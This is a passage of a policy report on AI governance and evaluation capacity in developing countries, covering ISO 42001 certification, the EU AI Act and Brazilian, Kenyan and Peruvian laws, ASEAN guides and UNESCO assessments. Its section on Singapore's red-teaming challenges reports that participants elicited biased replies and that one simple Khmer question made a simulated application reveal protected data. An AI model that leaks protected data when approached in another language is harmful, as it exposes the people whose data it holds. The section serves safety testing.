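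- to work with companies and governments on building AI capacity

The first could help countries that worry mainly about how institutions use AI. But the statement has no budget, deadline or target, so nobody can check whether its signatories have kept their word. Attendance was also lower than expected. ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) announced more than 300 participants from 65 countries, but the ITU later counted about 270 from 49.

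Most of this help teaches people to understand and apply standards, and much less of it pays for the time needed to write them. A donor who wanted African countries to influence SC 42 could pay a few experts to work on its standards one or two days a week for three years. That would cost far less than a testing centre, and the experts could then explain the resulting standard to companies and regulators at home.

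### Who benefits from a common standard

Common standards save countries the work of drafting their own, as their supporters argue. India would have gained little by spending four years on its own rules for internal audits and record-keeping, and a smaller country would have gained even less. A separate national standard would also force exporters to satisfy two sets of auditors. For this reason, diplomats who met at the United Nations Foundation in February 2026 called for mutual recognition, according to *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). They also called technical standards a "hidden power" in AI governance and warned that complex compliance rules could exclude small firms.

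The objection that standards favour the people who write them applies only weakly to ISO/IEC 42001, because it lets each organisation choose its own tests. It therefore doesn't impose a foreign list of harms, as an American bias benchmark that omits caste would, but for the same reason it transfers little evaluation capacity. Its writers did decide what counts as a well-managed organisation, and large companies that already had compliance departments could adapt easily.

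Helping to write standards will matter more if SC 42 starts to standardise tests. In 2024 the working group responsible for 42001 listed criteria and a method for evaluating trustworthy AI among its possible projects. Such a standard could settle which harms count and how to measure them, and 42001's history suggests that India might adopt it unchanged within months. India's role in editing the document on checking AI systems may therefore matter more than its vote. A country that can afford only one expert should probably send that person to a group working on tests.

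Certification is a burden on small firms, but the burden is hard to measure. Prabha, in *ISO 42001 Certification*, an article for a company that sells business services, estimates that certification in India costs 300,000 to 1.5 million rupees, or very roughly $3,000 to $17,000, and takes 90 to 180 working days. That cost would be negligible for HCLTech but not for a start-up with five employees. At the rates Akinode and colleagues paid in Africa, 300,000 rupees would pay three native speakers to mark 1,000 replies from each of five models. A start-up whose customers are all local might learn more from such a test than from certification. One that sells to European banks may have to be certified, and its government could pay part of the fee, as Rwanda's did for Ishyo Foods.

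Local auditors face a similar problem. Dias warns that overly demanding professional standards could drive assurance workers in developing countries out of business, because they have difficulty obtaining internationally recognised credentials and many have unconventional careers. Their foreign competitors are well established. DQS is German, as is TÜV SÜD, which audited Quadrasystems. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the Swiss company SGS certified KPMG India. These are only three cases, and the foreign companies employ Indian auditors, but a new local certifier would have to compete with companies that overseas customers already know.

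Providing accreditation locally, as India has done, or regionally makes more sense than dropping it. Dropping it would not help local auditors much, because foreign buyers would trust an unaccredited certificate from Nairobi even less than they trust certificates from there now. Countries too small to maintain their own expertise could share it. Kenya's accreditation body has already helped Uganda set up its national accreditation service, and the two could train assessors for AI together.

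Governments can also use certificates better when they buy AI. A health ministry choosing a certified chatbot should first check that the certificate covers the unit that built the chatbot. It should then ask for the results of the tests the vendor chose to run. If the vendor tested the chatbot only in English and the patients speak Kinyarwanda, then even if the vendor keeps good records, the ministry has a good reason to delay the purchase.

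## The EU AI Act as a model for national laws

A ministry can refuse to buy an untested chatbot, but it needs legal authority to stop a private clinic from using one. Legislators in Brazil and Kenya have drafted AI laws that draw on the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Peru already has a law with a similar structure.

### What the Act requires

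The Act sets stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) lists the Act's four tiers as unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules.

- **Banned uses** include social scoring, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places.
- **High-risk systems** are those used in areas such as hiring, education, essential services, policing and the courts. The developer must test and document the system, make human oversight possible, and show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. A company that merely uses the system has lighter duties.
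- **Limited-risk systems** include chatbots. Companies must tell people that they are dealing with a machine.
- **General-purpose models** require documentation and a public summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then also evaluate the model, try to break its safeguards, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

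### How European rules travel

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the worldwide spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". In her theory, a company that has to follow the EU's strict rules to sell in its large market may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Companies that have paid to comply may then lobby their own governments to impose the same rules on their domestic competitors. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that both steps will happen in Guatemala. Legislators can also borrow European text without being lobbied, because it is ready to use.

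The Act applies to companies outside the EU if their systems affect people inside it, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains. A Nairobi company would therefore have to comply when it screens job applicants for a German employer, but not when it does the same work for a Kenyan supermarket.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree about whether the company would treat both sets of applicants equally well, according to Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same AI model everywhere while giving the full documentation only to European customers. Christoph contrasts this with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which made companies rebuild their data systems and left them no reason to keep a weaker version for other markets. Iradukunda replies that the EU's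 code of practice for general-purpose models requires safety measures in the model itself, and that making a separate model for each market would be expensive.

Both arguments can be right about different products. A Kenyan who uses a leading chatbot may benefit from safety work done for European regulators, but one whose job application is screened by a local tool may not. Even the chatbot user may not benefit, because a safeguard that satisfies those regulators may still fail in Kiswahili. The Brussels effect is therefore a poor substitute for a national law or local tests.

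### Brazil and Kenya compared with the EU

The table compares the Act with the text that Brazil's Senate approved and the bill that Kenyan senator Karen Nyamu introduced. It draws on *Brazil's AI Act* by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) and a clause-by-clause commentary by the law firm Oraro.

| | EU AI Act | Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 | Kenya's AI Bill 2026 |
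|---|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Listed in the law | A similar list | A minister would name them later |
| High-risk areas | Include hiring, education, essential services, policing and courts | Similar, but without credit scoring | Include health, education, farming, finance, security and employment |
| General-purpose models | Separate duties | Separate duties | No separate duties |
| Main additions | | A chapter on individual rights; payment for training data | Assessments of job losses; prison terms |
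| Highest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian revenue | 5 million shillings |
| Enforcer | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | The data protection authority, as coordinator | A new AI Commissioner |
| Status in late 2026 | In force, applying in stages | Waiting in the lower house | A Senate committee advised against it |

Brazil's drafters deliberately changed the European model. The lower house had passed a lighter bill in 2021, but legal scholars and civil society groups said it protected rights too weakly. The Senate then asked a commission of jurists for a fuller text. The jurists adopted Europe's risk tiers and a similar list of bans, and also covered foreign companies whose systems have effects in Brazil.

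The largest addition is the chapter on rights, which would entitle people to know when they are dealing with AI, to get an explanation of automated decisions and to have a human make decisions that significantly affect them. The EU leaves much of this to the GDPR. According to Barbieri Advogados, a Brazilian harmed by an AI system could sue under the AI law, which may be simpler than relying on data protection law.

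Brazil would also go further than Europe on copyright. The Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) reports that developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used and pay the rights holders. Universities, museums and libraries could still mine these works for non-commercial research.

The Senate weakened other provisions. It cut back protections for workers after lobbying by industry confederations, and it left credit scoring off the high-risk list, although consumer groups wanted it included and the EU treats it as high-risk. This is a serious omission in a country where many people's access to loans depends on credit scores.

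Kenya's bill has the same four tiers as the Act but specifies much less. It bans "unacceptable" systems without naming any. The minister for information technology would define them in regulations, on the AI Commissioner's recommendation. A developer could not tell from the bill whether, for instance, Kenyan police could use live facial recognition.

The Kenyan bill would also place the duties for high-risk systems on anyone who develops or uses one, whereas the EU AI Act places most of them on the developer. A clinic using a foreign diagnostic tool would have to assess the tool's risks and its effects on human rights, and keep records of its training data for at least five years. The clinic would have to get those records from the developer, and a small clinic has little power to insist.

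The penalties would also hurt small organisations most. A fine of five million shillings, a little under $40,000, would be negligible for a large American AI company but could ruin a start-up in Nairobi. Offenders could also face up to two years in prison, and directors who knew of an offence and failed to prevent it would be guilty too. The drafting is also careless, since the penalties apply to offences under section 34, which is about public bodies, while the offences are in section 35.

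### Peru's law

Peru is the only one of the three countries that already has an AI law. Its Congress passed a short law in 2023, a year before the EU adopted its Act, although the European Commission's proposal had been public since 2021. In September 2025, the government issued a detailed regulation that follows the European pattern of banning some uses and adding duties for high-risk ones.

In a foreword to *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, calls Peru's law one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. But a law can regulate the use of AI comprehensively without covering the underlying models. In the jurisdictions they studied outside the EU, including Peru, Schwab and colleagues found no binding requirement for model developers to evaluate their models.

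The digital secretariat in the prime minister's office has to both supervise and promote AI, so it has the same conflict of interest as Rwanda's new AI agency.

### Who would enforce the laws

Brazil would give the main role to its data protection authority, the ANPD, which began work in 2020. Barbieri Advogados describe it as a young institution with few technical staff and a much smaller budget than its European counterparts. Brazil passed its data protection law in 2018, but the ANPD issued its first significant penalty only in 2023. If AI enforcement developed at the same pace, it might not work properly before 2030.

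The Senate's plan to give the ANPD new powers may also be unconstitutional, because in Brazil only the executive can propose laws that create or expand administrative bodies. The government sent Congress a second bill in December 2025 to fix this.

In March 2026 the ANPD began supervising three companies in a regulatory sandbox, where companies try out products under a regulator's oversight. According to TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026), one of them makes a medical AI system and assesses it with the help of health professionals. The University of São Paulo's AI centre is also involved. The sandbox is small, but it is giving the ANPD's staff practice in questioning developers about real systems.

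Kenya's bill would create a new office, headed by an AI Commissioner, to assess risks, audit high-risk systems, monitor them after sale, keep a public register, investigate complaints, run sandboxes and teach the public about AI. In Europe, developers, certification companies and established regulators share most of this work. The bill sets no minimum number of staff and leaves their qualifications to later regulations. Its list of the office's functions doesn't mention Kenya AISI, whose staff have already tested AI agents in Kiswahili.

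The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* reports that Kenya's 2026/27 budget has no specific funding for AI, including its regulation. The ministry plans to ask the Treasury and development partners for help. The bill would let the Commissioner accept grants and gifts, and does not exclude gifts from the companies the office would regulate. Passing the bill as it stands would be a clear case of premature load bearing, and perhaps of adoption on paper too.

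The Commissioner could delegate powers to existing regulators from the start, which would be more realistic than building a large new office. The central bank, for instance, already supervises lenders and could ask them how they test their credit-scoring systems.

### What the EU offers and what it gains

The EU provides these countries with money and advice in several ways. Global Gateway, its overseas investment programme, supports digital networks among other infrastructure. The EU's Digital Alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean combines investment with discussions of digital policy. In the twinning scheme, officials from EU countries work for months alongside their counterparts abroad, but the EU designed it mainly for its neighbours and for countries that want to join the EU.

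Twinning comes closest to what the ANPD or a Kenyan commissioner would need. A few experienced inspectors on loan for two years could show new staff how to read a developer's test results and when to reject them. Network cables have other benefits, but they don't help a regulator judge test results.

The EU gains when other countries adopt similar rules, because its companies then face fewer unfamiliar requirements abroad. The law firm Barbieri Advogados tells German and other European companies that a compliance programme designed for the EU Act would cover most of what Brazil's bill demands. The firm sells this kind of advice, but its reasoning is sound. Brazilian companies that export to Europe would save money in the same way. Brazilian companies with no European customers would bear the compliance costs without that saving, so they have more reason to object.

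### Pressure against copying

In Brazil and Kenya, the best-documented pressure has been domestic. Technology companies have warned that Brazil's copyright payments could drive AI training abroad and undermine 23 billion reais ($4.1 billion) of government investment in AI, according to The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn*. Artists and cultural groups reply that without a duty to pay, AI companies will use their work for free.

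Brazil's lower house planned to vote on the AI bill on 27 May 2026 but postponed the vote several times. TozziniFreire blames political deadlock, disputes over sensitive clauses and the October elections. On 5 November the committee was still waiting for its lead deputy's opinion, and about 40 related bills were attached to the AI bill. Any change would send the bill back to the Senate. Most of its rules would start 730 days after publication, so even a law published in early 2027 would have little effect before 2029.

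Kenya's Senate committee on technology thought the AI bill's penalties were too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Many Kenyan start-ups adapt free software for farming or health care and have no money for lawyers. The committee advised the Senate to wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The Senate listed the bill for a second reading on 26 November but had published no outcome by 1 December. The government expects to start work on its own AI bill in January 2027.

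Gichana (2026), in *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges*, recommends lighter rules and points to the United States, which leads in AI without a comprehensive AI law. The comparison is weak because American companies also have far more capital, chips and specialists, which Kenyan companies would not gain if the bill failed. Gichana's argument that the new office would duplicate the work of existing regulators is stronger, especially since the office has no budget.

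American trade policy is another deterrent. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. A month earlier, his administration had opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments. Neither move singled out AI laws, and Brazilian and Kenyan sources give domestic reasons for the delays. But a government that needs American chips and export markets has a reason to avoid a dispute, and it may not admit that this influenced its decision.

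Delays within the EU also support the opponents' case. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The analyst Anton Leicht, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, argues that repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement against leading developers have caused the Act to falter. He thinks countries without such developers should concentrate on how people use AI. Legislators elsewhere have little evidence on how the Act's high-risk rules work in practice, so it would be reasonable for them to wait a year or two to see the results. In the meantime, a country could adopt simpler rules, such as requiring public bodies to disclose which AI systems they use.

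### Copies or mixtures?

Kenya's AI bill is the clearest evidence of copying. TechCabal's *Kenya's AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* (2026) describes it as borrowing heavily from the EU, and The Standard's *Senator Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* reports that alignment with the Act is one of its aims. The bill's definition of a "provider" closely follows the Act's, down to the phrase "under their own name or trademark". The main difference is that the Kenyan definition leaves out general-purpose models.

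But some of the bill's wording that looks European originally came from the OECD. The bill describes AI as a machine-based system with varying levels of autonomy that infers outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU uses nearly the same definition, which it based largely on the OECD's.

The drafters also seem to have copied Kenyan law. A clause on the Commissioner's budget refers to reserves for whatever "the Data Commissioner may deem fit", but the bill has no Data Commissioner. Kenya's Data Protection Act does, so the phrase probably comes from there. That act resembles the GDPR, so some European influence may have arrived years earlier, through data protection law.

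Other parts have no close European equivalent. Companies would have to assess how many jobs an AI system might displace and help retrain workers. They would also have to design AI to enhance human abilities instead of replacing them. This duty would be very hard to enforce against a company selling an automated call centre, for example.

Brazil is even further from copying the EU Act, because its binding rules on AI so far come from industry regulators. The medical council now prohibits AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient, and the telecoms regulator has written eight principles for AI into its regulations. This is closer to Britain's approach, in which existing regulators handle AI, than to a single AI law. ASEAN's voluntary guidance offers Southeast Asian governments another alternative.

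Global counts of AI rules can overstate how much countries have copied the EU AI Act. Dhar credits the Act with roughly two-thirds of the enforceable protections that countries gained between the index's two editions, but the Act binds 27 member states at once, so much of that gain is probably inside Europe. Schwab and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied addressed at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, bans and incident reporting. Their sample included rich countries such as Japan and Britain, and only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law.

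Brazil and Kenya have borrowed the EU's risk tiers and some of its definitions, and written much of the rest themselves. This approach is mostly sensible. The critics whom Okolo and Raji cite worry that European rules will not suit countries with different social norms, economies and enforcement capacity. Brazil's rights chapter shows that legislators can adapt the model. Limited enforcement capacity is harder to address by redrafting, because someone has to check compliance with almost any duty.

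For AI evaluation, the most useful part of the EU AI Act to borrow would be the duty to test general-purpose models, which Kenya's bill omits. A Kenyan agency would struggle to enforce such a duty against a developer in California. It could more easily require anyone selling a high-risk system in Kenya to hand over the developer's test results, including results in Kiswahili if the customers speak it. The government could include this requirement in the bill it plans to start drafting in January and have Kenya AISI check a sample of the results.

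## Singapore and the voluntary guides of Southeast Asia

ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, has no parliament that could pass a regional law like the EU AI Act. In February 2024 its digital ministers endorsed a voluntary guide instead. *The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*, an ITU entry in a project database, credits Singapore with leading work on the guide. Singapore, whose income per person is roughly 30 times Cambodia's, also gives its neighbours free testing software and invites their researchers to test AI models together.

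### A guide built on Singapore's own

The guide, ASEAN (2024), is meant for organisations that develop or use AI for non-military purposes. It has seven principles, including fairness, transparency and security, and covers four areas of practice:

- who in the organisation is responsible for AI
- how much a person should be involved in an AI system's decisions
- how to manage data, models and risks
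- how to communicate with users and staff

These four areas come from Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework of 2020, which the guide cites and which uses the same headings. Both documents also describe the same levels of human involvement: a person makes the final decision, a person supervises and can step in, or the system decides alone.

The principles have more varied origins. *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024) traces them to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. ASEAN therefore borrowed from Europe too, but from its voluntary guidelines rather than its law.

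In January 2025 ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI. The extension (ASEAN, 2025) makes nine recommendations, the last two titled "Safety and Alignment Research & Development" and "AI for Public Good". Singapore's 2024 framework for generative AI also has nine parts, and the last two have the same titles. Juwita (2025) reports in *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* that the extension is also voluntary.

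A bank in Laos that followed the 2024 guide would assess the risks of its loan-approval system, decide whether an employee should confirm each decision, test regularly for bias and tell customers that it uses AI. But the bank would choose its own tests, and no outsider would check the results. Fong warns that even these steps could be expensive for small firms, which may have to hire consultants for work that a large company's own staff can do.

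### Why the rules are voluntary

Besides the lack of a regional legislature, Fong attributes the choice of a voluntary guide to the members' very different digital and regulatory capacities and the priority they gave to business innovation. In mid-2024, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand had specific AI governance policies. Cambodia, Myanmar, the Philippines and Vietnam mentioned AI only in wider plans, and Brunei and Laos had done neither. A binding regional agreement would have required Laos to enforce AI rules before its own policies mentioned AI.

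The EU wanted stricter rules than voluntary guides and hoped its AI Act would become a global benchmark. In 2023, the EU and its member states sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, according to BusinessWorld's *EU's AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*. South China Morning Post's *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark* reports that Singapore and many other countries preferred to wait and see.

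American companies had a more direct channel. That October, Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023) reported that Meta, IBM and Google had received a confidential draft of the guide for comment. An IBM executive welcomed the guide's similarity to an American risk management framework, according to CoinGeek's *Southeast Asia to pursue hands-off AI regulatory framework*. Fong writes that ASEAN consulted all its members, its foreign partner governments and industry, but doesn't mention consumer groups or trade unions.

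The companies got the light rules they wanted, but their comments probably weren't the reason. The draft Reuters saw was already business-friendly while the companies were still commenting on it, and Singapore's own framework was also voluntary. The comments may have changed details, but only comparing the draft with the final text could show that. LSE's *Southeast Asia artificial intelligence governance guide in formation* (2024) concludes that the guide puts regional development first and doesn't side with any great power.

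A voluntary regional guide also leaves governments free to go further, as Vietnam did when it passed its own AI law in December 2025. The speaker of the Philippine House of Representatives wanted regional legislation and suggested that his country might pursue it as ASEAN's chair in 2026, according to DW's *AI regulations*. As of late 2026, ASEAN has no such law.

Differences between national rules have since become a problem for banks that want to use the same AI in several countries. Daily Tribune's *ASEAN banks map regional AI governance framework* (2026) reports that the region's banking associations agreed in November 2026 to plan a common baseline. They will align the plan with the work of ASEAN's Working Group on AI Governance, which the 2024 guide proposed. If the banks make the baseline a condition of working together, it could have more practical effect than the guide.

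### AI Verify and Moonshot

The guide recommends AI Verify, Singapore's free software for testing AI. A bank could use it on a loan-approval model to compare error rates for men and women, see which facts about an applicant matter most, and check whether small changes in the data alter the result. AI Verify also includes questions about the bank's procedures, such as who is accountable for the system and how it manages data. The bank runs the tests itself, and the software sets no pass mark.

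AI Verify's technical tests suit systems that classify or predict. Project Moonshot, which Singapore released in 2024, is for the language models behind chatbots. It sends a model a set of test questions and scores the replies. Testers can add their own questions, including in languages such as Khmer, and can type in attacks and compare how several models respond.

It is harder to tell who uses these tools outside Singapore. Google, IBM and Microsoft were among the first members of the foundation that maintains AI Verify, but membership doesn't show that they test their products with it. The best-documented international use of Moonshot is in the AI safety institutes' joint tests, where Singapore ran the software for the other participants. India's IT ministry built its test suite on Britain's Inspect instead. It is unclear whether any public body in Cambodia, Laos or Vietnam regularly uses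 either Singaporean tool.

### Looking for bias in nine countries

Singapore's red-teaming challenge gave its neighbours a larger part in testing. Singapore's digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organised the challenge in late 2024 with Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how it worked.

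1. Experts from nine Asian countries met online to collect examples of local prejudices. They voted on the three kinds of bias that most concerned them in their own country.
2. In November, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore. They had about three and a half hours of training, according to the timetable in University of Tokyo (2024).
3. They spent two hours looking for bias in English and two hours comparing English with a regional language. They had to write as ordinary users would, without hacking tricks. They earned more points for getting a biased reply with a single prompt, because IMDA wanted questions that it could later turn into a benchmark.
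4. Annotators reviewed the replies that participants had flagged and decided which were really biased.

Each country tested three of four models without knowing their names. The models were Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, Cohere's Aya 23-8B and SEA-LION, which Singapore developed for Southeast Asian languages.

| Country | Partner institute in 2024 | Language besides English | Main concerns about bias | Partner in 2026 |
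|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mandarin | National identity, geography, gender | Concordia AI |
| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender | Same |
| Indonesia | National research agency (BRIN) | Indonesian | Social and economic status, geography, religion | Same |
| Japan | University of Tokyo | Japanese | Gender, social and economic status, ethnicity | Japan's AI safety institute |
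| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social and economic status | Same |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay | Ethnicity, religion, social and economic status | Same |
| South Korea | Naver | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance | Same |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai | National identity, social and economic status, geography | Same |
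| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age | Same |

Some of these concerns would be easy to miss from abroad. The Vietnamese participants worried about prejudice against the young, because people in Vietnam tend to defer to their elders. One Singaporean asked a model to write a conversation between three prisoners convicted of gambling, drunkenness and drug use, and give them suitable names. The model gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian one and the drug user a Malay one, which matched local stereotypes.

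Participants flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of them as biased. About 86 percent of the accepted examples took only one prompt to elicit. Gender bias was the largest category, at 26 percent. An online round in December drew 308 people from seven countries, added Tamil and produced another 1,887 accepted examples.

Annotators accepted 67.2 percent of the flagged replies in regional languages and 49.2 percent of those in English. These figures don't measure how often the models were biased, because they exclude replies that nobody flagged. IMDA's staff judged the English replies, while each country's own annotator judged those in its language. If IMDA's staff were stricter, that could explain part of the gap. IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills affected the comparison and that people put different prompts to different models. The challenge showed that bias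 was easy to find in all these languages, but it didn't establish how much worse the models were outside English.

### What the partners kept

IMDA published its method and the instructions for participants and annotators, so any partner could repeat the exercise. By IMDA's count, each participant found about 30 accepted examples during the half-day. Five people could therefore collect about 150 in a day, though they would still need a platform, access to the models and someone to judge the replies.

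IMDA named only one follow-up by a partner, in India, where the government's AI mission was considering a similar exercise with more regions and languages. IMDA planned to use the results to build benchmarks and automated tests. It is unclear whether the other partners are allowed to reuse the examples from their own languages or have run any tests with them.

In Adan and colleagues' terms, the partners had some design authority, since they chose which prejudices mattered, but IMDA and Humane Intelligence controlled the scoring and the platform. Seven of the nine institutes took part again in 2026. A returning university team can train new members, but its return doesn't show that it can organise a test without IMDA.

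### Cambodia and Laos join

The first challenge included only five of the ten countries then in ASEAN. The second had more than 80 participants from 14 countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) lists Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines among the newcomers. The Cambodia Academy of Digital Technology was the Cambodian partner. Laos took part through its technology ministry, which also sent observers.

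This time participants tried to make simulated AI applications reveal protected data. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to extract the data from an application in English, but a single simple question in Khmer worked at once. One person's experience with one application is weak evidence about Khmer chatbots in general, but any government planning to offer services through a chatbot should want to know whether such failures are common.

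Because the theme had changed, Cambodia and Laos missed the workshops where other countries defined their own kinds of bias. They gained practice in attacking an application, but no list of Khmer or Lao stereotypes for testing the next model.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia has promoted a more permanent arrangement. ASEAN's members adopted the Declaration on the Establishment of an ASEAN AI Safety Network at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Free Malaysia Today's *Secretariat for Asean AI Safety Network to be based in KL* (2026) describes the network's job as strengthening cooperation on training, regulatory preparation and safeguards, which does not commit it to testing models.

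Malaysia is to host a permanent secretariat for the ASEAN AI Safety Network. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected Launch 2026* adds that a council of senior ASEAN officials would set its direction. In *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety*, MyDIGITAL expects foreign governments, international organisations, companies and universities to help with training and research.

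The network has made little visible progress. In *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit* (Kao, 2025), delivered in August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general said he expected the network to be formally established by early 2026. In January 2026 Malaysia's digital minister confirmed that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur. The network's budget and staffing are unclear, and so is how much work the secretariat has done since then. If companies pay for much of the network's training, the network will need rules to stop them from steering it away from their own products.

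A small secretariat could still bring the Cambodian and Lao teams together soon to adapt the 2024 bias exercise to their languages, using the instructions IMDA has already published. That would need a modest budget and a few good organisers, and the results would show whether the network can do practical work as well as hold meetings.

### The OECD's workshops

The OECD, with support from Japan and Britain, has concentrated on helping officials apply principles they have already accepted. It held workshops in Bangkok in 2025 and 2026 on its AI Policy Toolkit, which helps a government map its existing policies, choose priorities and find examples from other countries. According to the OECD's *From dialogue to delivery*, participants wanted help deciding the order in which to act and coordinating between ministries.

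Such help can improve governance. For example, an official might discover that the health ministry buys AI without consulting the people who wrote the national AI strategy. But the toolkit doesn't assess how AI systems perform, so the ministry can't use it to check whether a chatbot works in Lao before buying it.

### Capacity or a shared text?

Vietnam has gained more than Cambodia or Laos. Hanoi University of Science and Technology has taken part in both challenges, and the country has enough engineers to build on that experience. Its AI law could also give public bodies a reason to ask for tests. However, two short exercises directed by Singapore don't amount to a national testing programme.

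Cambodia has made a start with its place in the second challenge. *Japan backs ASEAN's needs-driven AI development initiative* (The Nation, 2026) reports that it also agreed with Japan in January 2026 to cooperate on a Khmer language model. Building the model could produce Khmer data and train Cambodian engineers, both of which a testing team would need. Testing the model before public bodies use it would be an obvious first job for the Academy of Digital Technology.

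There is little public evidence of transfer to Laos beyond a shared text, some contact with foreign experts and one red-teaming exercise. The Lao ministry's involvement is encouraging because the same officials may later write rules or buy AI systems. But there is no sign yet that Laos has a team with the staff, money and mandate to repeat a test.

Regional figures can hide these differences. The ASEAN Foundation says its AI programme has trained more than 100,000 people in the region, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *ASEAN unveils digital outlook, AI readiness research* (2026). But the foundation's research, supported by Google's charitable arm, found uneven institutional capacity among ASEAN members. General AI courses help people use chatbots sensibly, but few participants will learn to design an evaluation.

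Singapore has its own reasons to help. It will chair ASEAN in 2027, and its digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants more small firms to use AI and more data to move across borders, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore to push wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Singaporean companies operating across the region would benefit from both, and from neighbours having AI rules similar to Singapore's. Singapore also obtains test data in other countries' languages, as it does in the joint tests.

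Teo promised more shared language models, governance toolkits and training, and argued that most countries can't realistically own every part of the AI industry, from chips to applications. That is sound advice for Laos, which doesn't need its own chips or models to test somebody else's, but does need a few people with time to do the testing. Singapore could use its year as chair to pay for small Khmer and Lao teams for three years and let them run Moonshot themselves, with their own questions and scoring rules.

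## UNESCO's readiness assessments and the proposed UN fund for AI

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, helps governments assess how ready they are to use and govern AI. By November 2025 it was doing this in more than 70 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a fund of up to $3 billion for AI skills and equipment in the poorest countries, but no pledges to it are publicly known.

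### What UNESCO asks

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the legally non-binding Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in November 2021. Paragraph 49 commits UNESCO to developing a method for showing states how prepared they are to carry out the Recommendation. UNESCO launched this method in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) groups its assessment questions into five dimensions.

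| Dimension | Examples of questions |
|---|---|
| Legal | Is there a special approval process before the government buys AI? Can regulators or courts request information about how an AI system works? |
| Social and cultural | Is there data to train AI in all the official languages? How large is the gap in internet use between men and women? |
| Scientific and educational | How many AI researchers does the country have per person? Do universities teach AI ethics? |
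| Economic | How much do companies spend on AI services? Do they buy them at home or abroad? |
| Technical and infrastructural | How far away is the nearest data centre? Does the country help write AI standards in bodies such as ISO? |

The legal questions are useful because they may prompt a ministry with no approval process for buying AI to create one. UNESCO also counts the ability to assess AI systems as part of a country's capacity. The assessment covers details such as the number of top-ranked competitors on the data-science website Kaggle, but it has no question about whether the country has a body that tests AI models, or whether anyone has test data in the local languages. A government could therefore complete the assessment without learning whether anyone has checked its health ministry's chatbot.

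An assessment usually goes as follows.

1. UNESCO secures the support of senior politicians and sets up a national team of officials, academics, companies and civil society groups.
2. A consultant or research organisation coordinates the work, and UNESCO trains the team.
3. The team answers the questions. UNESCO can fill in many of the figures beforehand from public databases.
4. The team presents a draft report at a workshop and collects comments.
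5. UNESCO publishes the report, with a roadmap of the institutions and rules the country should build or improve. The government can ask for another assessment later.

How thorough an assessment is depends on its budget, and one consultant may have to cover several countries. India's assessment was large. The law firm Ikigai Law carried it out with UNESCO and the government's AI mission, and the report draws on consultations with more than 600 people and organisations, according to Digital Watch's *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India’s progress and gaps in ethical AI* (2026).

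### Who pays for the assessments

Outside donors pay for most of the work, in batches of countries. UNESCO (2025) describes three main funders.

| Funder | Countries covered |
|---|---|
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the American foundation that Vilas Dhar heads | 15, in batches of four, five and six |
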